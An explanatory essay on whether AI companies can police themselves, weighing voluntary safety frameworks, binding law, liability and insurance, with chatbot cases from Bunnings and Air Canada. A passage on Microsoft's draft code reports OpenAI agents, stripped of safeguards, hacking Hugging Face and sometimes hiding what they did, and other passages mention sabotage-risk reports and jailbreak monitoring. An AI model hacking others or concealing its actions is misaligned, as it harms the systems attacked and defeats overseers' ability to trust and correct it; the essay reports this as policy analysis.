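# Can AI companies police themselves? Self-regulation, law, insurance and outside oversight

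## What self-regulation, regulation, liability and insurance each do

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Most of the safety rules that artificial intelligence (AI) companies follow work this way. The company decides which dangers to test for, runs the tests and judges the results.

Governments, courts and insurers are the main candidates for policing AI companies from outside. Regulation, liability, insurance and a company's own promises differ in when they take effect and who enforces them.

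| Lever | What it is | When it takes effect | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise about safety that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it | Whenever the company chooses | The company, under pressure from customers, staff and the press |
| Binding rules | Legal duties such as testing, reporting or audits | Before any harm occurs | A government agency, through orders and fines |
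| Liability | The legal duty to pay for harm | After the harm | The injured person, through a court |
| Insurance conditions | Terms that a company must meet to get cover or to collect on it | When the company buys or renews a policy, and again when it claims | The insurer, by charging more, refusing cover or refusing to pay |

The best-known voluntary commitments in AI are frontier safety frameworks, which are policies developers publish on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they apply. A developer can revise its framework as the technology changes, but can also weaken it.

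Liability applies only after harm has occurred, but companies can anticipate it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the prospect of paying as a direct financial incentive to look for risks before release. Damages go to the victim and fines go to the state, and one event may lead to both. The incentive weakens once the possible damages exceed the company's assets. A firm with $50 million in assets loses no more from a $5 billion judgment than from a $50 million one. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the full damages it may owe.

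Liability is much of the reason companies comply with insurers' conditions. A company that nobody can sue has little reason to buy liability insurance, and an insurer cannot make a company meet its conditions if the company does not need its cover.

Self-regulation, regulation, liability and insurance all work better when somebody outside the company can check what it is doing. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) defines third-party auditing as an independent examination of a company's accounts, operations or compliance, and certification as formal recognition that the company meets a standard. An outside body that checks a company's safety claims against a standard is called an independent verifier. Governments can do similar work with their own staff. An auditor who finds a fault usually cannot force anyone to fix it, but a newspaper can report the finding,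 an agency can act on it, a claimant can use it in court, and an insurer can raise the company's premium.

### One faulty answer and two companies

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, put an AI assistant on its website. A customer in Queensland asked it how to replace the plug on an extension cord. Harry Booth reported in the trade publication Internet Retailing that the assistant gave six-step instructions for a job that only a licensed electrician may legally do in that state. Booth reported no injury. Bunnings has since begun replacing the tool with Buddy, a new assistant it built with Google Cloud using Google's Gemini technology.

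Suppose Buddy made the same mistake. The customer follows the steps, wires the plug wrongly and starts a fire, which burns the customer and damages a neighbour's house.

Google is the developer here, the company that trains the AI model. Bunnings is the deployer, the company that uses the model in its own products or operations. In its terms of use, Bunnings describes Buddy as "powered by a third-party LLM", a large language model that another company supplies. Google decides how to train the model and which general safeguards to build in, while Bunnings decides what job the assistant does, which questions it should hand to a human and what warnings customers see. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer. OpenAI trains its own models and offers them to the public as ChatGPT, so there was no retailer between OpenAI and the user in the suit that CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice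 nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes.

Voluntary commitments would do little about the plug. Frontier safety frameworks deal with dangers on the scale of weapons and major cyberattacks. The Australian government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard is more relevant because it covers data quality, governance and limits on what an automated system may do, but it is non-binding, as Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* (2026) points out. Bunnings did regulate itself after the real incident, once the press had the story. It told Booth that it had strengthened its safeguards so that the assistant would refer questions about electrical and plumbing work to a qualified tradesperson, and it put a warning above the chat box.

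Australia's consumer law applies to the retailer, Bunnings. The national consumer regulator warned in 2025 that companies whose AI tools mislead customers may face enforcement and significant penalties, according to Inside Retail. A misleading answer can break the law even if nobody gets hurt. A stricter rule might require Bunnings to test the assistant on electrical questions before launch, or require Google to report serious failures.

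After the fire, the customer and the neighbour could not sue Buddy. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that, at least in English law, they also could not hold Bunnings liable for Buddy's mistake as an employer is for an employee's, because an AI tool is not a person. They would have to show that a company was itself at fault. Under the terms of use, which the neighbour never agreed to, customers rely on Buddy at their own risk, though Bunnings concedes there that Australian consumer law gives customers guarantees it cannot exclude.

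Few such cases have reached a court, so *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by a team of barristers in England (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), sets out how existing law would apply. An Australian court need not follow it, but would start from a similar idea of negligence: someone who owes others a duty of care, falls below a reasonable standard and so causes foreseeable harm must pay for it. Whittaker (2026), who sat in the expert group that the barristers consulted, summarises the result in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A careless user of AI, which here would include a careless deployer, is likely to be liable, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not liable if the harm came from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. Google's position would be open to argument, since it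 sells this product to retailers as a shopping assistant, and people who shop for hardware will predictably ask about wiring. English law also has strict liability for defective products, under which the victim need not prove carelessness, but at present it covers AI only inside a physical product such as a robot.

A company that loses in court may still be able to pass the cost on to another company. According to Ashurst (2026), companies in an AI supply chain divide the risk by contract, through warranties (promises about the product), indemnities (promises to reimburse the other side) and caps on what either side can owe. An indemnity is worth only what the supplier can pay, so Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* advises buyers to ask whether the AI provider has insurance.

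### How insurance works

A company pays an insurer a regular premium, and in exchange the insurer promises to pay certain losses. The company pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. For example, a retailer might have a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $10 million above it. If a fire causes a $600,000 loss, the retailer pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $500,000. If the loss is $15 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the retailer pays the other $5 million.

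Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a customer, on what conditions and at what price. It gives an insurer its greatest influence over how a company behaves. Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI, lists the tools in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026): requiring a customer to meet a safety standard before it gets cover, charging safer customers less, auditing or monitoring customers, and refusing to pay when a customer has broken the terms. Risk-based pricing means charging each customer according to how risky its own conduct is, not only by its size or sector.

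For the burns and the damaged house, Bunnings would probably turn first to its commercial general liability policy, a broad policy that most businesses carry for injuries and property damage. Google might turn to technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in technology services. According to Tomei and colleagues, AI losses may also involve cyber, professional, media and employment liability policies, depending on the use. Most of these policy forms are older than generative AI. If a policy neither names nor excludes AI losses, lawyers call this silent coverage, and the insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced. Affirmative coverage names the AI losses that the insurer will pay for. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy, and some insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI.

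Insurance works by pooling risk. If 1,000 retailers each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, each one's expected annual loss, the probability times the amount, is $10,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year from the group, and if the claims are independent of one another, there will be between four and sixteen in about 96 years out of 100. A premium of $15,000 from each retailer would cover the claims in roughly 19 years out of 20. Most retailers are content to pay more than their expected loss because the premium replaces a small chance of a ruinous bill with a modest, certain one.

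If all 1,000 retailers run the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a single flaw in it harms a customer of every one of them, each retailer's expected loss is still $10,000. But the insurer may now go many years without a claim and then, in a year it cannot predict, face $1 billion in claims against $15 million in premiums. This is a correlated loss, one failure that produces claims from many of the insurer's customers at once. Even a weak correlation makes the number of claims vary much more from year to year. The variance of that number is *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of insured customers, *p* is each one's chance of a claim and *ρ* is the correlation between any two customers' claims. In this example, raising *ρ* from zero to 0.01 increases the standard deviation from about three claims to about ten.

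*A Regulator's Introduction to the Insurance Industry* (Klein, 2005) lists four conditions that make a risk insurable, and the first includes independence. The others are that losses are accidental, that they can be measured, and that customers can afford a premium that covers the insurer's costs. Klein adds that few real risks meet all four conditions exactly, and that the further a risk departs from them, the harder it is to insure.

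Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance. In one common form, the insurer pays claims up to an agreed amount and the reinsurer pays the excess. This spreads a large loss across more companies, though Klein notes practical limits to how much risk insurers can spread this way. Companies that cannot find insurance, or dislike its price, sometimes set up their own insurer. A captive insurer is a subsidiary that insures its parent company, so the loss stays within the corporate group. A mutual insurer is owned by the companies it insures, so rivals pay for one another's accidents and have a reason to watch one another.

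Insurance can also make safety worse through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. For example, a retailer with generous cover may skip a round of tests on its chatbot. Deductibles and limits counter this by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder, but they also reduce the policyholder's protection. Insurers can also encourage care by offering discounts for precautions.

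Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose half of the 1,000 retailers are careful, with an expected loss of $5,000 each, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $15,000 each. An insurer that cannot tell which are which must charge everyone at least the average, $10,000. Some careful retailers decide this is too much and leave, which raises the average loss of those who remain. The insurer then raises the premium, and more careful retailers leave. In the extreme case, Klein writes, the pool collapses. Insurers use questionnaires, scans and audits to measure how careful each customer is, so that they can set its premium accordingly.

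### From incident to claim

All of this takes time, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, illustrates. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website. The chatbot wrongly told him that a passenger could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets, applied for the refund on 17 November and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. On 8 February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides did not settle. On 14 February 2024 the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot's information and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

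So a deployer paid, fifteen months after the advice. An insurer would almost certainly have paid nothing, because a sum that small would fall within the deductible. After a serious injury, the company would report the claim to its insurer, an adjuster would investigate and recommend a settlement, and the insurer would check the policy's conditions and exclusions before paying or refusing. At renewal, the insurer may charge more or ask for new safeguards, but by then the company may be running a different model.

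Delay can also determine whether a loss is covered. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines a claims-made policy as one that pays only if both the event and the claim fall within the policy term. If bad advice in November leads to a lawsuit the following spring, and a new one-year policy starts in between, the loss could be covered by neither policy, though many insurers agree to cover events back to an earlier date.

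### Four positions and five questions

People who would let AI companies set their own safety rules argue that developers know their systems best and can change rules faster than a legislature can. Supporters of binding rules and government oversight reply that every company is tempted to skimp on safety to compete, so the law must impose the same duties on all of them. Those who favour liability and insurance would make companies pay for the harm they cause and let insurers, with their own money at stake, price the risk and demand precautions. Others want private overseers to check the companies, while government sets the goals and supervises the overseers.

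Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

1. Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises?
2. Did cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, make the companies that bought it more secure?
3. What do insurers now demand of companies that use AI?
4. Do legal requirements change what AI developers do?
5. Who can insure the largest AI losses, and who can prevent them?

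## The case for letting AI companies set their own safety rules

Supporters of self-regulation disagree about how far it should go. Some want the government to stay out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, argues that the law must not try to keep up with technology, however fast technology changes, partly because of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that regulates it. US federal policy has at times leaned the same way. Aguilera, in *The Perils of Self-Regulation*, describes how the Trump administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI and replaced it with one that put deregulation first.

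Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, makes a more practical case in *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026). He argues that Congress is slow and divided, that the Supreme Court has made it easier for companies to challenge agencies, and that the states are producing a patchwork of AI rules. He therefore expects much of American AI governance to come from industry self-regulation in the near term. He prefers a demanding version, with industry bodies that have enforceable rulebooks, audits, and penalties such as loss of membership or certification.

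Others see self-regulation as a stage on the way to law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Wildeford calls voluntary commitments a better starting point than critics think, but he expects stronger measures to be needed soon.

### How a frontier safety framework works

By the time of the Paris summit, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published frontier safety frameworks or something close to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was among the earliest.

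A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another of its thresholds covers models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, because they might speed up the development of even more powerful ones.

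The company then tests each new model for these capabilities by giving it tasks that stand in for the dangerous work and seeing how far it gets. Staff must try hard to get the model's best performance, for example by letting it reason step by step or by taking the best of several answers. Otherwise a dangerous model could look safe because the tests missed what it can do.

If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 version required stricter standards both for security, so that nobody steals the model, and for deployment, so that users cannot easily misuse it. The plans for deployment had four layers:

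- limits on who may use the model with weaker safeguards
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan prompts and answers as they appear
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards

Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders.

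Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, which may be a matter of judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out had become difficult and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy, adding regular risk reports on all its deployed models and a public list of safety goals. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports, but Anthropic still decides whether to release a model.

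### What companies can do that legislators cannot

A developer knows its model before anyone else does. It has the training records, the unreleased versions and the logs of what users try to do. An agency would have to get all this from the company and hire people who could understand it. But governments know more than companies do about some weapons and some attackers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) gives government expertise and sensitive data as reasons for officials to test the most advanced models themselves. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, therefore goes too far when it claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules.

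Companies can also correct their rules quickly. After Anthropic rewrote its rules in February 2026, readers pointed out that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress was ambiguous. It could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or only that researchers become twice as productive. Just over five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve. If the same sentence had been in a statute, a legislature would have had to amend it or a court would have had to interpret it. Microsoft has also revised its internal Responsible AI Standard, adding chapters that separate the duties of developers from those of deployers, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

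Early laws may also lock in the wrong tests. Anthropic's original policy named some placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model works on its own, and the company later replaced them with a test it considered better. A law that named the old tasks would have kept developers running them. But Anthropic later listed the switch among the cases where it had arguably not followed the letter of its policy, and outsiders would have had to trust its judgment that the new test was better.

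Wildeford warns against hasty regulation by citing the National Environmental Policy Act. Full environmental reviews of American projects under the act have sometimes taken more than four or five years, delaying clean energy. The example is a good argument against slow permits and overly detailed rules, but a weaker one against a law that sets a goal and lets an agency update the tests.

### From voluntary practice to law

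Aviation is Wildeford's main precedent. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and regulators later built on them. The history also gives the other side some support, because the US government stepped in before the industry had finished this work. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 already provided for federal licensing of pilots and certification of aircraft.

Voluntary practices can gain legal force without a new statute. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. Suppose most developers test their models for help with cyberattacks before release, and one developer skips the test. If its model then helps someone shut down a hospital, the victims can cite the other developers' testing as evidence that it was careless. Wildeford draws here on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and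 Anderljung. The argument is weaker if the whole industry skips the test.

Existing laws already apply to AI companies. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission relied on a 1991 law about recorded calls. Wildeford reports fines of $6 million for the consultant and $1 million for the company that transmitted the calls.

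Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. A bank that buys an AI model can ask about its safeguards and change supplier after a bad incident. Suppliers can also impose safety rules on customers that have not written their own. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, part of the contract for customers who build on its AI services, requires them to detect fraudulent users and put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs.

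Customers mostly punish the failures that hurt them, though. A bank will care more if a model leaks its data than if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Some safety work requires companies to cooperate with their competitors. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. According to *Our mission*, the Forum aims to identify best practices, advance safety research and help companies, governments and others share information. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

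In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws in their models or safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company discovers a new jailbreak, the others can check whether it works on their models too. They may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum has used the material to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer it has made anyone's models.

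The Frontier Model Forum also argues that badly designed laws could discourage companies from sharing information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. If telling a rival about a near miss triggered a duty to report it to a regulator, a company might tell nobody. The Forum accepts that governments may require reports of serious incidents, but wants those incidents defined narrowly, with voluntary channels for the rest.

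The Forum does much less than the industry bodies that Gavoor has in mind. It does not audit its members' safety practices or fine them. Antitrust law, which he regards as the main legal limit on self-regulation, makes it hard for the Forum to do much more. If six competitors agreed to delay their next models for safety reasons, they would be restricting supply, as a cartel does.

### Microsoft's draft code

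On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. The code sets out how the models should behave, whereas a frontier safety framework tells a company what to do about its models. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). If a model can complete a task only by breaking the code, it should leave the task undone.

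Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) connects that last rule with an incident in July, when OpenAI agents without their usual safeguards hacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, and they sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Microsoft had been working on the code since the spring, so the hack cannot have been the original reason for it, but the draft came out within two months of the incident.

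The code also takes positions on questions that a legislature might avoid for years. Microsoft asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic, in its equivalent document for its Claude models, describes itself as "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status. A defender of self-regulation can reasonably argue that it is too early for the law to choose between these positions.

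Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks and plans to use the code in training its models from 2027. It says it will accept less capable models if safety requires it. Microsoft has not yet had to give anything up to keep that promise, and no outside body can enforce it.

### Does the AI industry suit self-regulation?

Self-regulation is most likely to work when an industry has few firms, each firm can see what the others are doing, an accident at one damages them all, and everyone expects a law if self-regulation fails. City Journal adds that the companies have to collaborate, and concedes that this is the biggest obstacle because AI companies are used to competing.

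There are few leading developers, but the Forum does not include all of them. xAI, G42 and all Chinese developers are outside it. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. Deployers, by contrast, include any shop with a chatbot, and there are far too many of them to monitor each other.

Outsiders can see only part of what the developers do. Anyone can read Anthropic's policy and published risk reports, but most of the testing happens inside the company, and rivals learn about a problem only if the company chooses to share it.

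Nuclear operators set up peer review because they believed that one plant's accident could turn the public against all of them. AI executives sometimes express a similar concern. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the Hugging Face hack "a warning shot" and urged the leading companies to coordinate. But unhappy customers of one AI company can switch to another, so a company may also gain business from a competitor's accident.

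It is hard to say how credible the threat of law is. Gavoor favours relying on self-regulation because Congress is stalled and agencies are weakened, but these are also reasons for companies not to fear regulation very much. City Journal argues instead that the momentum for new rules is probably unstoppable, given public anger about data centres, and advises the industry to organise before Congress acts.

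### Do voluntary rules hold back binding ones?

That advice illustrates what critics dislike about self-regulation. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), an executive at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, saw such efforts as more of the deflection that technology companies had practised for decades. Griffin wrote that without penalties or a watchdog the promise of safety was just "a handshake agreement". Politicians who announce such promises can claim to have done something, and may feel less pressure to pass a law.

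Gavoor, who defends self-regulation, writes in a passage City Journal quotes that companies adopt voluntary rules partly "to stave off federal or state intervention", and that the threat of regulation falls when the rules are effective. If companies follow the rules because of that threat, effective rules could gradually remove their reason to comply. Gavoor also suggests that Congress could later write industry practices into federal law and use that law to override state rules that conflict with it or go too far.

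Wildeford replies that voluntary rules can help bring about binding ones, because they show legislators what is workable and let the public hold companies to their promises. Microsoft's conduct supports him. It published a safety framework in 2025 and its draft code in September 2026, and on 8 December 2026 its president, Brad Smith, called for a US law requiring safety tests of the most advanced models. Smith said voluntary disclosure was not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft wants governments to run tests before release and to build on the industry's existing standards. Writing its own rules did not stop Microsoft from asking for a law, but it was still trying to catch up with the leading developers, so the law would probably have affected its rivals first.

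Wildeford is less sure that there is time. The aviation industry had decades to turn its practices into rules, and engineers could learn from each crash. AI is developing much faster, and he worries that its first major failure could be too large for anyone to learn from.

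## The case for binding rules and government oversight

Many supporters of binding rules do not think AI companies are unusually reckless. They argue that a careful company loses business to careless competitors, and that a law can prevent this by requiring the same care from all of them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while all three worked at OpenAI.

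### Why both developers skip the safeguard

Suppose two developers, A and B, together earn $10 billion a year from a market they share. Each decides whether to adopt a safeguard, such as three months of extra testing, which costs $1 billion. If only one developer skips it, that developer releases its model first and takes $3 billion of business from the other. Skipping the safeguard also risks an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry, so each developer that skips adds $2 billion to the expected losses of both A and B. The table shows what each earns, in billions of dollars.

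| | B adopts the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the safeguard** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A loses 1, B earns 6 |
| **A skips it** | A earns 6, B loses 1 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B adopts the safeguard, A earns $6 billion by skipping it and $4 billion by adopting it. If B skips it, A earns $1 billion by skipping it and loses $1 billion by adopting it. Either way, A earns $2 billion more by skipping it, and so does B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both skip the safeguard and earn $1 billion each, though they would have earned $4 billion each if both had adopted it.

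Now suppose the government fines any developer that skips the safeguard $3 billion. The fine is larger than the $2 billion gain from skipping it, so both developers adopt the safeguard and earn $4 billion each. But the government has to be good at catching offenders. If it catches only half of them, the expected fine falls to $1.5 billion, which is less than the gain.

A and B could instead promise each other to adopt the safeguard, but each would still gain $2 billion by breaking the promise. An agreement to delay their models might also violate antitrust law, whereas obeying a safety law would not.

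### A developer outside the rule

Suppose a third developer, C, works in a country where the rule does not apply, and the market is now worth $15 billion. C skips the safeguard and takes $1.5 billion of business from each of the others. C earns $6 billion, while A and B earn only $0.5 billion each. A and B are still better off than with no rule, because then all three would skip the safeguard and lose $1 billion each.

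But if C takes more than $3 billion in business from each of them, A and B would earn more if the government repealed the rule, and they would probably lobby for that. The public might still want to keep the rule, because one developer without the safeguard is less dangerous than three. That would no longer hold if C grew so much that its model did most of the damage.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing AI development alone would let China take the lead.

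### Do AI companies face this dilemma?

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer slower progress but could not slow down alone. Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause development if safety fell too far behind, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead", as an executive put it in remarks Semafor reported. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Executives have an obvious interest in blaming competition for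 their own decisions, but they are also asking for rules that would bind them.

The dilemma depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and how the market responds. They also argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

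If the danger to the companies is small, they may all prefer to skip the safeguard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (*Falling Behind*, 2026) describes a game in which two developers earn 2 points each per round if both are unsafe and 1 point each if both are safe. They are better off overall when both are safe only if unsafe development carries more than about a 13% risk of losing everything. Below that, neither would want a rule requiring safety, and the case for one would rest on the harm to other people.

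Even a government that trusted AI companies to restrain themselves would have a reason to make them disclose what they are building. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, constant racing is no longer stable because a company does better by pausing, so companies may restrain themselves without a law. But restraint is harder to sustain if the companies can hide their newest models from each other, since one can build up a lead before the other notices.

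Rules may also have to cover the speed of AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists. It uses a borrowed scenario, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, in which the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In the model, a common rule that set the pace that best served the three companies jointly would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the risk would still be 47%.

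A rule that only required every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% would leave the risk at about 54%, because developers would respond by racing faster. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that five leading developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed.

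The argument from competition applies less well to deployers, such as shops with chatbots. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing deployers. Competition generally leads the deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because it pays for the safety work but other companies receive part of the benefit. In a related model, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules that apply only to deployers can make the final product less safe, because the developer can cut its safety spending when the law forces deployers to make up the difference.

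### People who never agreed to the risk

The table of payoffs includes only the companies' own money. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may be neither customers nor shareholders of the company that trained it. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on people who have no choice. The author wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but concedes that it does not solve every problem. For example, competitors can often use the results of one company's safety research, so each company has a reason to leave that research to others.

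Liability can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but it deters less once the damages exceed the company's assets and insurance. An article in Noema discusses a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people and proposes punitive damages as the solution. Supporters of binding rules would rather have such a system tested before its release, because compensation cannot reverse deaths.

Courts and insurers also need information that companies may prefer to keep private. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that governments should therefore make companies report their risks and incidents. Its precedent is cybersecurity, where companies kept most attacks quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Insurers first concentrated on breaches of personal data, partly because state laws made companies report them. Schwarcz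 and Wolff think governments could have required wider reporting twenty years earlier if they had not assumed that insurers would collect the data.

Voluntary disclosure lets the company control what outsiders see. The British MP Liam Byrne complained in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its use of AI for safety work (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A regulator could let a company withhold dangerous technical details from the public, but would read them itself.

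### Who should decide?

Some decisions about AI depend more on values than on technical knowledge, such as how much risk of a cyberattack a country should accept in exchange for faster medical research. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that companies can supply the expertise to measure such risks but have no democratic authority to accept them for everyone else. Amodei has said that he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, including himself, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

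The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, took this argument further in its open letter of March 2023. It asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The institute also objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders.

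On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants people to be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, independent experts to check how developers manage the risks, and developers to report incidents quickly. Burnham told MPs that some people at the AI companies had said governments needed to intervene. But he announced no new legal duties for developers that day, and instead asked them to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the government's AI Security Institute.

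An elected government may also decide to have few rules. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac poll in which nearly 70% of US adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

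### Objections to binding rules

Regulators usually know less about AI than developers do, and legislatures are slow. Amodei gives this as the reason Anthropic did not push for binding safety tests in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four of them: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The legislature would name the dangers, and specialists could update the tests without a new law. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators, like insurers, would struggle to know which safeguards to require. This matters less for a duty to report incidents, which can begin before anyone knows the best safeguard.

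Compliance can also turn into paperwork. Amodei warns that if a company commits to a rigid list of safety requirements, minor ones may take up 95% of its compliance work while the list misses some of the biggest dangers. He says Anthropic has seen this happen repeatedly with its own voluntary rules, which are much easier to change than a statute. Hadfield and Freedman would have the government specify the result and let companies choose the method. For example, a developer would have to show that its model does not help people make biological weapons, and filing documents would not be enough. This works only if someone can measure the result, and tests can miss things a model can do.

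Rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. In the summer of 2026 Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman each published a plan for regulating the most powerful models. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports critics' fear that certification would require lawyers and security teams that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford but start-ups and open-source developers cannot. All three plans would spare smaller models, and Amodei's would apply only above a threshold of computing power. These exemptions would help start-ups that build modest models or adapt someone else's, but not those that want to compete with the leaders. Exempting a competitor whose model could be as dangerous as the leaders' would defeat the purpose of the rules, but the government could pay for its tests.

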